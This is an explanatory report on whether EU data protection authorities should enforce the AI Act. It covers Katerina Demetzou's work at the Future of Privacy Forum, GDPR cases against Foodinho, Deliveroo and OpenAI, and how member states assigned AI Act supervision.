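# Katerina Demetzou and the Future of Privacy Forum on data protection authorities as AI regulators

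## Who is Katerina Demetzou, and which authorities are in question?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act lets member states choose from a wide range of national bodies to enforce it. Among the candidates are the data protection authorities (DPAs), the independent public bodies that already enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers use personal data, so DPAs had reason to examine them well before the AI Act. Member states differ on whether DPAs should now enforce the AI Act too.

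Katerina Demetzou is a data protection lawyer who worked on the GDPR, automated decisions and the AI Act at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit based in Washington, D.C. She trained at two data protection authorities and has written about the assessments required under the GDPR and the AI Act. FPF's staff follow what data protection authorities do about AI, and the organisation runs events where regulators speak.

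The DPAs have asked to be AI regulators. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, called on member states to appoint them, citing their "experience and expertise" with AI's effects on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*. The EDPB was recommending its own members, but the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, also called the DPAs "strong contenders" in CPDP's *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms*, the programme text for a May 2025 conference panel.

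The AI Act itself sets a precedent by making the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the enforcer for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS already oversaw how those institutions handled personal data. In a March 2026 speech, the EDPS (2026) recalled that many early commentators took this as a suggestion that member states do the same. Member states chose differently, and the EDPS said the most important reason was the scope of "the market". Understanding that reason requires some knowledge of what each law covers.

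### The two laws and the bodies that enforce them

The GDPR has governed the processing of personal data since 2018. It protects people whose data others collect, store or analyse, regardless of the technology used. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For example, Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A data protection authority (DPA) can investigate a controller, order it to stop processing data and fine it. The law requires the authority to act independently of the government.

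*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that the EU first conceived the AI Act as product safety legislation. Many of the Act's mechanisms come from the rules for goods such as machines and medical devices. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, and puts strict requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products that already need an outside check under EU law, such as lifts or toys. The rest serve purposes in eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, policing and migration. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters like data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In seven of the eight sensitive areas, the company responsible does this itself. A market surveillance authority,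 the national body that checks AI systems on the market or in use, may therefore be the first outsider to look at the result.

The Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as ensure that products are safe, so two different kinds of public body have a plausible claim to enforce it. Inspectorates that have spent decades on machinery know how to test a product and take it off the market, while DPAs have experience judging what organisations do to people through their data.

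Suppose a software firm builds a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to hire shop staff. The firm is the provider under the AI Act because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. It will usually also be the controller under the GDPR, since it decides to collect the applicants' data and what to do with them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act* said the same of the "user", the draft's word for the deployer, and added that the provider would more often be a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

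Serban and colleagues note that if the chain put its own brand on the program, it would become a provider, with a provider's duties. A provider that also decides why and how to use the applicants' data is a controller too. It must then carry out a conformity assessment and, where the processing is likely to be high-risk, a DPIA.

Suppose the program rejects an applicant and she complains. The DPA can ask the supermarket chain whether it had a lawful ground to process her data and gave her the information the GDPR requires. The market surveillance authority can ask the software firm whether the program meets the AI Act's requirements, and can ask the chain whether it used the program properly. If the program runs on a large language model from a third company, the AI Office is also involved. This part of the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different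 tasks and which other firms use to build their systems. One rejected application can therefore involve three authorities, or two if the country has made its DPA the market surveillance authority.

| Body | Role under data protection law | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (national) | Enforces the GDPR | Acts as market surveillance authority where the member state designates it |
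| European Data Protection Board (EU) | Brings the national DPAs together to agree on how the GDPR applies | Has no enforcement powers of its own |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (EU) | Supervises the EU's institutions | Acts as market surveillance authority for those institutions and can fine them |
| Market surveillance authority (national) | None, unless it is also a DPA | Checks AI systems and enforces the Act against those responsible for them |
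| AI Office (European Commission) | None | Supervises general-purpose AI models and helps coordinate enforcement |

When an AI system processes personal data, both the GDPR and the AI Act can apply. The DPA keeps all its existing powers even if the government assigns enforcement of the AI Act to another authority. The GDPR already obliges DPAs to deal with such systems, so the dispute is about whether to add to their work.

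But the two laws differ in scope. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment under the AI Act whether or not it processes personal data. AI that controls a safety component in a lift, for example, may process none, in which case a DPA would have no authority over it under the GDPR. This is probably what the EDPS meant by the scope of "the market". A DPA that took on the whole Act would have to supervise lifts, toys and pressure equipment.

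The Act lets governments choose one or more authorities and does not prescribe what kind, as CNIL's *AI Act* (2024), a notice from the French DPA, points out. The law firm CMS gives the total in the title of its article, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which works out at more than seventy for each member state. The article also counts 208 authorities that protect fundamental rights. By comparison, most member states have one DPA, with Germany the main exception. CMS concedes that a single AI regulator would be simpler but considers it impossible because AI is used in every sector. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the first 14 national plans available, found that states relied more on existing institutions than on new ones, and that some gave their DPAs a role while others did not.

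According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against any state that failed to do so. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, and its rules on general-purpose models followed in August. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, delayed them and changed parts of the supervision. Descriptions of who enforces what, and from when, may be out of date if they were written before that amendment.

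### Demetzou's career

Demetzou earned a law degree from the University of Athens in 2012 and a master's degree in law and technology from Tilburg in 2015. She then worked as a legal and policy trainee at two of the authorities in question: the EDPS in Brussels, where she joined the Policy and Consultation Unit, and the Hellenic Data Protection Authority in Athens. These details come from her Future of Privacy Forum staff profile, *Katerina Demetzou*.

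In 2016 she began doctoral research at Radboud University in Nijmegen, under Mireille Hildebrandt, on the meaning of "high risk" in Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires a controller to carry out a DPIA when its processing is likely to create such a risk. The AI Act uses the term in another sense. Under the GDPR, the controller has to judge the risk itself, with help from guidance and from lists that the national authorities publish, whereas the legislature wrote the high-risk categories into the AI Act, so a company mainly has to check whether its system falls into one of them. Radboud University's *PhD research Katerina Demetzou* gives the project's duration as 2016 to 2024. The university's notice of the defence, *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, which shares its title with the thesis, set the date for 2 March 2026.

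She held at least three posts at FPF alongside this research. Her speaker page at ITIF, another Washington think tank, is titled *Katerina Demetzou* and lists her as policy counsel for global privacy. It also lists a November 2022 webinar on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. FPF's list of training faculty gives her title as senior counsel. She had become an affiliated researcher by the time of an older version of FPF's *Staff* page, and a later version no longer lists her.

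She had left FPF by April 2025. According to a note in that month's conformity assessment guide, she and Vasileios Rovilos worked on it during their time at FPF, and nothing in it represents the position of their current employers. The note does not name those employers, and no public statement of her current post has turned up.

### The Future of Privacy Forum and its funding

FPF describes itself as a catalyst for privacy leadership and scholarship. It has staff for the United States, Europe, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and works on topics from advertising technology to student privacy. Its support comes from the chief privacy officers of more than 175 companies and from several foundations, according to *Jules Polonetsky*, an undated biography of FPF's chief executive on the website of Technion, an Israeli university. The biography includes the US National Science Foundation, a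 federal agency, among the foundations. It gives no amounts, so it does not show the companies' share of the budget.

FPF's corporate support matters when reading its work on enforcement. Large companies that process personal data in Europe answer to the DPAs, and many also build or use AI, so they have an interest in which authority supervises them and how strict it is. That does not make FPF's accounts of the law wrong, and most of them can be checked against the statutes and decisions they describe. But it is a reason for more care when FPF recommends what regulators should do. The conformity assessment guide has a second commercial connection, since FPF produced it jointly with OneTrust, which sells compliance software.

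### Who wrote what

Much of the material on DPAs and AI published under FPF's name is not Demetzou's. The dblp entry *Katerina Demetzou*, in a computer science bibliography, was last updated in April 2024 and lists six academic publications, three of them hers alone. The earliest, *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (Demetzou, 2019), grew out of a 2018 summer school in Vienna. In it, she examined what the GDPR means by risk and named AI among the technologies that affect the answer. A 2019 journal article examined the DPIA and the unclear concept of high risk, and a 2020 conference paper drew lessons from national authorities' lists of processing that always needs a DPIA. The 2020 paper deals most directly with the authorities' own output. The list may be incomplete, because a bibliography of this kind can easily miss work in law journals.

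The other three have co-authors. Two are on narrower subjects, software architecture and the tracking of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The third, *The thin red line* (Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Vale, 2023), bears directly on AI. It studies case law on automated decision-making, in which machines make or help to make decisions about people. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is FPF's vice president for global privacy. The findings belong to all three authors, and the bibliography doesn't show who contributed which part.

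The conformity assessment guide is also joint work. Its first edition came out in November 2023, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF resources on the EU AI Act*, while the Act was still under negotiation. Future of Privacy Forum's announcement, *FPF and OneTrust Release Collaboration on Conformity Assessments*, named Demetzou as the contact. The updated 2025 edition lists her as third author, after Andreea Serban and Rovilos. The guide covers the assessment and what companies must do to comply, rather than which authority should enforce the Act.

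FPF's earlier post comparing conformity assessments with DPIAs is harder to attribute. Its subject is close to Demetzou's doctoral research, but the closing credits name only Lee Matheson and Zanfir-Fortuna, as editors and contributors, so its arguments are best credited to FPF. Other colleagues regularly followed the authorities, including Christina Michelakaki, who tracked the decisions of the EDPB and the national DPAs as a policy counsel.

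The views in FPF's event reports come from the speakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024* (2024) covers a meeting on how the AI Act fits with the EU's other data laws, with sessions on the AI Office and on the DPAs. One session ranged from the DPIA to the systemic risks of generative AI, which is close to Demetzou's field. Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025 Report* (2025) has a chapter on the DPAs that includes a session on the Irish authority's supervision work and its part in "responsible AI innovation". If an Irish official defended that work there, that is the official's position, not FPF's, let alone Demetzou's.

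The available record doesn't show whether Demetzou supports making DPAs market surveillance authorities. No signed text by her for or against the idea has turned up, though she may have discussed it in an interview or on a panel. It would be a mistake to infer sympathy with these authorities from her traineeships at two of them, or the opposite from her years at an organisation with corporate backers.

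## What does Demetzou's work show about how these authorities already regulate AI?

Demetzou's most relevant publication is *The thin red line*, which appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* in July 2023. As the subtitle indicates, she and her colleagues wanted to refocus data protection law on automated decision-making, using lessons from case law and a global perspective. Her co-authors, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Sebastião Barros Vale, had already written a report on European cases, which FPF published in May 2022. Demetzou was not an author of that report.

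According to its launch post, *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the Future of Privacy Forum collected more than 70 publicly available documents from 18 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EDPS. Nineteen were court rulings. The rest came from DPAs and included opinions and general guidance as well as enforcement decisions, so the total is not a count of penalties. The collection can show what DPAs are able to do about AI under the GDPR, but not how often they do it or how many complaints they did not act on.

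The report's main finding was that DPAs and courts had used the whole of the GDPR against harmful automated decisions, including where its specific rule on such decisions did not apply.

### How the GDPR reaches an AI system

The specific rule is Article 22, which *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks down into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, that processing must use personal data, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. DPAs treat Article 22 as a prohibition, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let people give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

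Most disputes are about the word "solely". The supermarket chain in the earlier example, which buys a program to rank job applicants, might have a recruiter approve each rejection, but the decisions could still count as solely automated. According to *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), authorities and courts look at whether the human has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and whether staff are properly trained. A recruiter who approves whatever the program suggests might not count as human involvement. To decide whether the effects are significant, enforcers consider factors such as how long they last and whether people lose income.

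The rest of the GDPR applies even when Article 22 does not. The controller needs a lawful ground for using the data, and several DPAs found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had none. The processing must also be fair and the data accurate. People have a right to information, and the Austrian and Icelandic authorities have ordered companies to tell individuals which factors went into an automated score and why they received that score. Riskier processing needs a DPIA.

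A DPA can order a company to change a system or stop using it, and can also fine the company. For the more serious breaches, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Delivery riders in Italy

Italy's DPA, the Garante, used most of these rules against two food delivery companies in 2021. One was Foodinho, which belongs to the Spanish group Glovo and had 19,000 riders in Italy, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Foodinho scored its riders, and those with higher scores could book delivery slots earlier. Another system, Jarvis, allocated orders.

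The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists the breaches. Foodinho had not told riders that it was profiling them or how the scoring worked. It had kept their data too long and given too many staff access to it. It had not carried out a DPIA, although its algorithms could shut some riders out of work. On Article 22, the Garante accepted that the automated decisions were necessary for the riders' contracts, but found that the company had given riders no adequate way to reach a human or contest a decision. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It also ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate, and to prevent discriminatory use of ratings from customers and restaurants.

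The Deliveroo case followed six weeks later, and the order shows how a DPA can inspect such a system. In June 2019, officials spent two days at the company's Italian offices and examined its software directly. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) records that about 8,000 riders booked their shifts on Mondays, in three groups admitted at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. The groups depended on how often riders were available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and whether they turned up for booked shifts. The app logged each rider's position every 12 seconds. The inspectors also saw that the default screen showed riders from every country where Deliveroo operated.

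Deliveroo said it had not done a DPIA because it did not think its processing met the criteria. It also argued that its UK parent company had full control over the profiling. The Garante nevertheless fined the Italian company €2.5 million. Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists the missing DPIA and the missing safeguards under Article 22 among the breaches. A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies* reported that Deliveroo, like Foodinho, had to start checking the accuracy of its algorithms' results.

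The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a post from November 2022, pointed out that Article 22 does not expressly require such accuracy checks. The Garante had read the duty into the GDPR's more general wording. That made the law more useful against a faulty algorithm but left companies less certain of what they had to do. FPF suggested that the AI Act should state the duty explicitly.

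A Milan court annulled the Foodinho fine in 2022 because it came to 7.29% of the company's turnover, and the judges took 4% to be the limit. Those figures imply a turnover of about €36 million and, under the court's reading, a maximum fine of about €1.4 million. In September 2023 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, held that the judges had misread the rule. Resta (2023), in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, explains that the limit is €20 million, or 4% of turnover if that is higher. The Court of Cassation sent the case back and added that judges may reduce a fine instead of annulling it.

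By then the Garante (2024) had opened a new inquiry into Foodinho after a rider died and the press reported that the company had disconnected his account. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). The company had tracked riders' locations even after working hours. The Garante also banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identity. The second, larger fine suggests that the first decision was not enough to make the company comply, although the two cases covered partly different practices.

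### A bank's callers and a university's exams

A bank in Hungary used AI to analyse recordings of customers' phone calls. The software was supposed to detect emotion so that staff could call back the most upset customers first. The Hungarian DPA found in early 2022 that the bank had no valid ground for this and had not properly informed its customers or respected their right to object. It fined the bank more than €650,000 and gave it 60 days to comply. It did not apply Article 22, the GDPR's specific rule on automated decisions, because the software made no decision itself and only gave staff a basis for further action. The case supports the FPF report's main finding, since the authority imposed a substantial penalty without relying on that rule.

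The Hungarian decision also came before the AI Act's rules on the same technology. A November 2022 FPF post noted that the Commission's proposal did not treat commercial emotion recognition as high-risk, and suggested that decisions like this one could point to future additions to the high-risk list. The final Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.

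The Portuguese case concerned a university that used proctoring software to monitor students during online exams. Staff had the power to make the final decision about a student. FPF concluded from the case that this power alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. Staff also need training or clear instructions on when to follow the software and when to overrule it, because otherwise they may simply defer to it. FPF's accounts of the case mention no sanction.

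Courts and regulators in other countries reached different results on similar software. Digital Freedom Fund's *Automated proctoring software* reports that an Amsterdam court found one university's use of Proctorio lawful in the circumstances, while the Garante found that Bocconi University in Milan had broken the GDPR by using Respondus. The facts differed, so these outcomes don't necessarily conflict. But a company selling exam software across Europe could not have relied on one decision to predict the next.

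### ChatGPT in the Italian courts

The Garante's best-known AI case began with a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. After reading about it in the press, the Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative (Garante, 2024). Before the end of the month it imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on the service, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy by making its privacy policy easier to find and giving people in the EU a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. In early 2025, the Garante used a similar power to restrict the processing of Italian users' data by the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026).

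The Garante issued its final decision on ChatGPT on 2 November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained the model on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not given users the required information. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance. The court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

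On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the information campaign, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reported. It did so on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the DPA of the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland's authority had become the lead for OpenAI. The full grounds became available in May, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Published accounts do not make clear whether the Garante has appealed.

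The annulment means that the fine no longer counts as a successful use of the GDPR against a large AI developer, but not that OpenAI's training was lawful or that the Garante misunderstood the technology. The temporary limitation achieved more, because OpenAI changed its service within weeks. Jurisdiction had been less of a problem in the Foodinho case. The Spanish DPA had agreed in 2019 that Italy should handle it, and the Court of Cassation later held that the Garante can penalise an Italian company that makes its own decisions about its riders' data.

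### Conformity assessments and DPIAs

In both rider cases, the Garante had to judge whether a company should have assessed its own system before using it. Demetzou worked on this kind of duty under the GDPR, in her doctoral research on DPIAs, and under the AI Act, in the conformity assessment guide. The two assessments can cover the same system but differ in several ways.

| | DPIA | Conformity assessment |
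|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | The controller, often the organisation that uses the system | The provider, with an outside body in some cases |
| What triggers it | Processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | A system that falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories |
| When | Before the processing starts, with a review if the risk changes | Before the system goes on sale or into use, and again after a substantial modification |
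| Against which standard | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and how it could harm people | The Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, with technical standards as the usual way to meet them |
| For whose protection | Mainly the people whose data the controller uses | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system could harm |
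| Part played by the authority | The controller must consult the DPA first if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority can check the result afterwards |

The firm that developed the program for ranking job applicants would do one conformity assessment for the product. Each supermarket chain that bought it would need to consider its own DPIA, because one chain might use the ranking to decide whom to interview first and another to reject people outright. The provider's assessment can't show whether a particular chain's use of the program is fair to its applicants. The chain usually can't see how the provider trained the program, but FPF noted that the Act requires providers to give their customers information they can use in a DPIA.

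Some systems need only one of the two assessments. FPF gave the example of a social media recommender system, which was not on the Act's high-risk list but could still need a DPIA. For systems that need both, the EDPB and the EDPS proposed in 2021 that GDPR compliance be a condition for the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules. The final Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data to state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with the GDPR.

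### How much of this experience fits the AI Act

The DPAs' experience matches the AI Act most closely where the Act deals with people's rights. FPF's November 2022 post compared the draft list of high-risk uses with the cases in the May report and found that most of the uses overlapped with those cases. DPAs or courts had already dealt with university admissions, hiring, the management of workers, public benefits and credit scoring. An official who has examined how Deliveroo ranked its riders would be better prepared to assess other software that manages workers. DPAs had also handled tax fraud detection and online advertising, which the draft list left out.

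In the Italian cases, the Garante told the companies to check their algorithms' accuracy, but the abstract of the Foodinho order gives no acceptable error rate and mentions no testing of the software by the Garante itself. Under the AI Act, an authority may have to decide whether a provider's own product tests were good enough and whether the system meets a technical standard. The Deliveroo inspection shows that DPA staff can examine a working system and find faults in it, but the faults they found concerned who could see which data.

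Participants discussed the laws' different purposes at a closed meeting that FPF and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held in Brussels in November 2022. Michelakaki, in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, reports that industry representatives saw no practical sense in reading the AI Act from a data protection point of view. They had an interest in saying so, because many of their companies already answered to DPAs. But other participants pointed out that the Act covers systems that harm people without using any personal data, and DPAs have no GDPR cases of that kind to draw on.

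The difference between the GDPR's focus on controllers and the AI Act's focus on providers is easy to overstate. FPF pointed out that a provider is likely to be a controller as well when it uses personal data to develop a system. This allowed DPAs to act against Clearview AI and the Garante to investigate OpenAI. In those cases the DPAs were already dealing with developers, although mainly about where the data came from and whether the company had a right to use them. A split between user and developer can still complicate a case, as Deliveroo's defence shows, since the Italian company used a system whose logic its British parent had designed.

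DPAs' experience is most relevant to the AI Act's bans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first post in a 2026 series, notes that some of the banned practices had already led to enforcement under the GDPR. The ban on scraping facial images to build recognition databases covers much of what DPAs objected to in Clearview AI. In 2022, FPF suggested that the planned ban on social scoring might cover SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud in neighbourhoods with many poor or minority residents. A court in The Hague and the Dutch DPA had both found SyRI unlawful.

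Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. When FPF published the post in early 2026, none had announced any action. Until they do, the GDPR decisions are among the few examples of how European regulators treat these practices.

But a GDPR decision does not settle what the AI Act bans. According to the Commission's guidelines on the bans, a system the Act allows may still be unlawful under the GDPR, for example because the company has no legal basis for using the data. FPF also raised the reverse problem, in which an automated decision meets an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR but involves a practice the AI Act prohibits. Under its own terms, the Act does not affect the GDPR, and FPF asked which law would then prevail. The exception probably lifts only the GDPR's own prohibition and leaves the AI Act's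 ban in place, but no authority or court has yet had to decide the point.

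## Should data protection authorities enforce the AI Act, and which countries chose them?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and mostly leaves the choice to the government. The authority must act independently and impartially. A state that names several must make one of them the single point of contact for the public and for authorities elsewhere in the EU.

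Article 74 of the AI Act narrows the choice of authority by setting defaults. The inspectorates that already check products such as lifts and toys also check the high-risk AI in them, and financial supervisors check the high-risk AI that banks use in their services. Governments can depart from these defaults if they make sure the authorities coordinate.

Article 74(8), the rule that favours DPAs, covers high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and democratic processes, along with biometric systems used for those purposes. For these uses, a member state must appoint either a DPA or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal justice. Those articles govern a supervisory authority's independence and the appointment of its members. A government can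 choose a body other than its DPA, but it must then find or create one with equivalent independence.

The EDPS's role as enforcer for the EU's own institutions has one exception, the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that all three rules are still in force. The larger change is that Article 75 now makes the AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a company sold the police a tool built on its own model, the company would answer to the AI Office, while the police force would still answer to the national authority. The EDPS remains responsible for systems that EU institutions use, according to the amendment's preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database.

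The EDPS has been preparing for its new role since August 2024. The Act also makes it responsible for the conformity assessment of some biometric and emotion recognition systems meant for EU institutions, so it may have to approve a system and later police it. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) described the EDPS's work so far, which was mostly preparatory. As head of the EDPS, he wrote to the institutions before the bans took effect in February 2025 and asked them to look for prohibited practices, but none reported any. A voluntary survey found the highest concentration of potentially high-risk uses in security and justice and in employment. Both results are self-reported, so they provide little evidence of how the EDPS would handle an institution that resisted.

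### The EDPB's recommendations

In Statement 3/2024, issued shortly before the Act entered into force, the EDPB recommended that member states appoint their DPAs rather than an equivalent body for the uses in Article 74(8). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study by Shadée Pinto, gives the EDPB's general reasons: DPAs are independent, have experience with related matters and have the necessary legal and technical skills. Independence probably matters most for these uses, because the authority may have to investigate the police or a ministry.

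For other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, the EDPB asked governments to consider appointing their DPAs. The argument from experience is stronger here because DPAs had already handled cases in both fields. Longinidou's analysis for the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, quotes the EDPB's description of DPAs as "indispensable actors" in the safe deployment of AI.

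The EDPB also wanted DPAs to be the single points of contact. It argued that their central place in digital regulation would ease dealings between the parties and lead to a "unified, consistent and effective" approach across sectors.

That unity would mostly be limited to individual countries. Wiewiórowski reminded members of the European Parliament that the EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act. Even if every country appointed its DPA, those authorities would have to coordinate their AI Act cases through the European AI Board, where all market surveillance authorities meet. They could not ask the EDPB for a binding decision, which they can do in GDPR disputes.

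### The arguments for and against

Michelakaki reports that at the closed meeting FPF co-hosted in November 2022, some speakers wanted DPAs to be the main enforcers, and others said they should be neither the sole nor the main ones. She does not name the speakers. Representatives of both DPAs and industry attended, so the views may partly reflect what the speakers stood to gain or lose from the choice.

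Some experts at the meeting said DPAs often lacked the expertise and resources to deal with AI systems. Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw takes a more favourable view of their expertise. In *What should be the role of DPAs in enforcing the EU AI Act?*, an article for the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business, she draws on a study of enforcement across the EU to conclude that DPAs are well suited to overseeing high-risk systems and that most have enforced data protection law in cases about automated decisions. Some DPAs have had no such cases, however, and even the experienced ones may have had little practice with product tests. Member states can get some help under the Act from a scientific panel of independent AI experts, possibly for a fee.

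Karolina Mojzesowicz of the European Commission raised a related doubt at FPF's November 2023 symposium. Marcu and Michelakaki (2024) report in *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2023* that she considered data protection only a small part of the AI Act. She questioned whether data protection professionals were best placed to help carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must complete. Jocelyn Aqua of the consultancy PwC replied that nobody can do such an assessment alone, and that data protection professionals already work with engineers, product teams and finance departments on DPIAs. The two speakers were discussing staff inside companies, so the exchange bears only indirectly on regulators. But a DPA could also reply that it wouldn't be working alone, if it had engineers to work with.

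The range of products the Act covers is a more serious difficulty, but a government can leave lifts and toys to the inspectorates, as Article 74 does by default, and appoint its DPA for uses that mainly affect people's rights. France took roughly this route in 2025, when it gave its DPA, the CNIL, 15 areas of AI use. But the resulting scheme has 17 market surveillance authorities, and Pinto calls it complex and fragmented.

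Longinidou sees a case for DPAs because the GDPR and the AI Act share principles such as transparency and fairness, and because the two kinds of authority are similarly independent. But she warns that a double role could blur the line between the two laws. For instance, an official who obtained a company's training data for an AI Act check might be tempted to use it in a GDPR case. The EDPS has put its AI Act staff in a separate unit to keep the roles apart. In March 2026 it was still considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between the two sides, including on access to confidential information. National DPAs could also separate their staff, although this would be harder for a small authority.

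Germany's government had a different objection to DPAs, which it said in its draft law "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights". It therefore presented excluding them as a way to remove barriers to innovation. The German DPAs quoted this passage in protest and called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their protest had merit because protecting those rights is one of the AI Act's aims. The government's worry makes more sense as a prediction that DPAs would give too little weight to an AI system's benefits.

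Arnal (2025) offers some evidence for that worry in *AI at Risk in the EU*. She argues that inconsistent enforcement of the GDPR, more than the regulation itself, is holding back AI in the EU. By her count, companies face up to 46 different interpretations: 27 from the member states, 16 from the German states and three from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Her main example is Meta, which announced in May 2024 that it would train its AI model on Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan in June after the Irish DPA asked it to, and also paused it in the UK. In September Meta said it could go ahead in the UK. The EDPB did not issue its opinion until December, and it left individual cases to the national authorities. Arnal notes that the British regulator never formally approved the plan, which makes the contrast between the UK and the EU less sharp.

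Arnal's argument is about the GDPR and does not show that governments should keep DPAs from enforcing the AI Act. DPAs keep their GDPR powers either way, so appointing a different regulator adds an authority without removing the one that caused the delay. Her remedy is a stronger EDPB. Participants at the 2022 meeting raised a broader concern and advised against letting each country choose its authority. Some wanted enforcement at EU level, with a possible role for DPAs. The Act still lets each country choose, but Article 75 now moves some of the work to the AI Office.

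Germany may soon reduce its share of the 46 authorities. KIberblick's *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (2026) reports that the cabinet agreed on 2 December 2026 to move supervision of businesses, as far as possible, from the 16 state authorities to the federal data protection commissioner. The two-page plan is not yet law. If parliament passes it, Germany will have a single DPA for most companies, but it will already have assigned enforcement of the AI Act to another body.

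A country may be able to use its DPA's knowledge without appointing it. The 2023 symposium report gives an example in its part about DPAs, which deals with the EU's laws on large online platforms. Annemarie Sipkes of the Dutch consumer and markets authority said that her staff involve the Dutch DPA as soon as they find a privacy issue, under a written agreement between the two authorities. Article 77 of the AI Act similarly lets authorities that protect fundamental rights ask a market surveillance authority for documents about high-risk systems, and the preamble to the 2026 amendment says that they should get an answer without undue delay. But a DPA that hasn't been appointed cannot order a provider to fix a breach of the AI Act, so it has to persuade the market surveillance authority to act.

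### What the member states decided

Pinto examined the 14 national designs available in official or draft documents by 23 July 2025, just before the deadline. Nine made the DPA a market surveillance authority and five left it out. Only Luxembourg also made its DPA the single point of contact. These figures mix laws with proposals, and only Denmark and Lithuania had completed their legislation. A minor party proposed the Bulgarian design, and the German one came from an unofficial draft that predated the 2025 election. Without those two, the count is eight to four.

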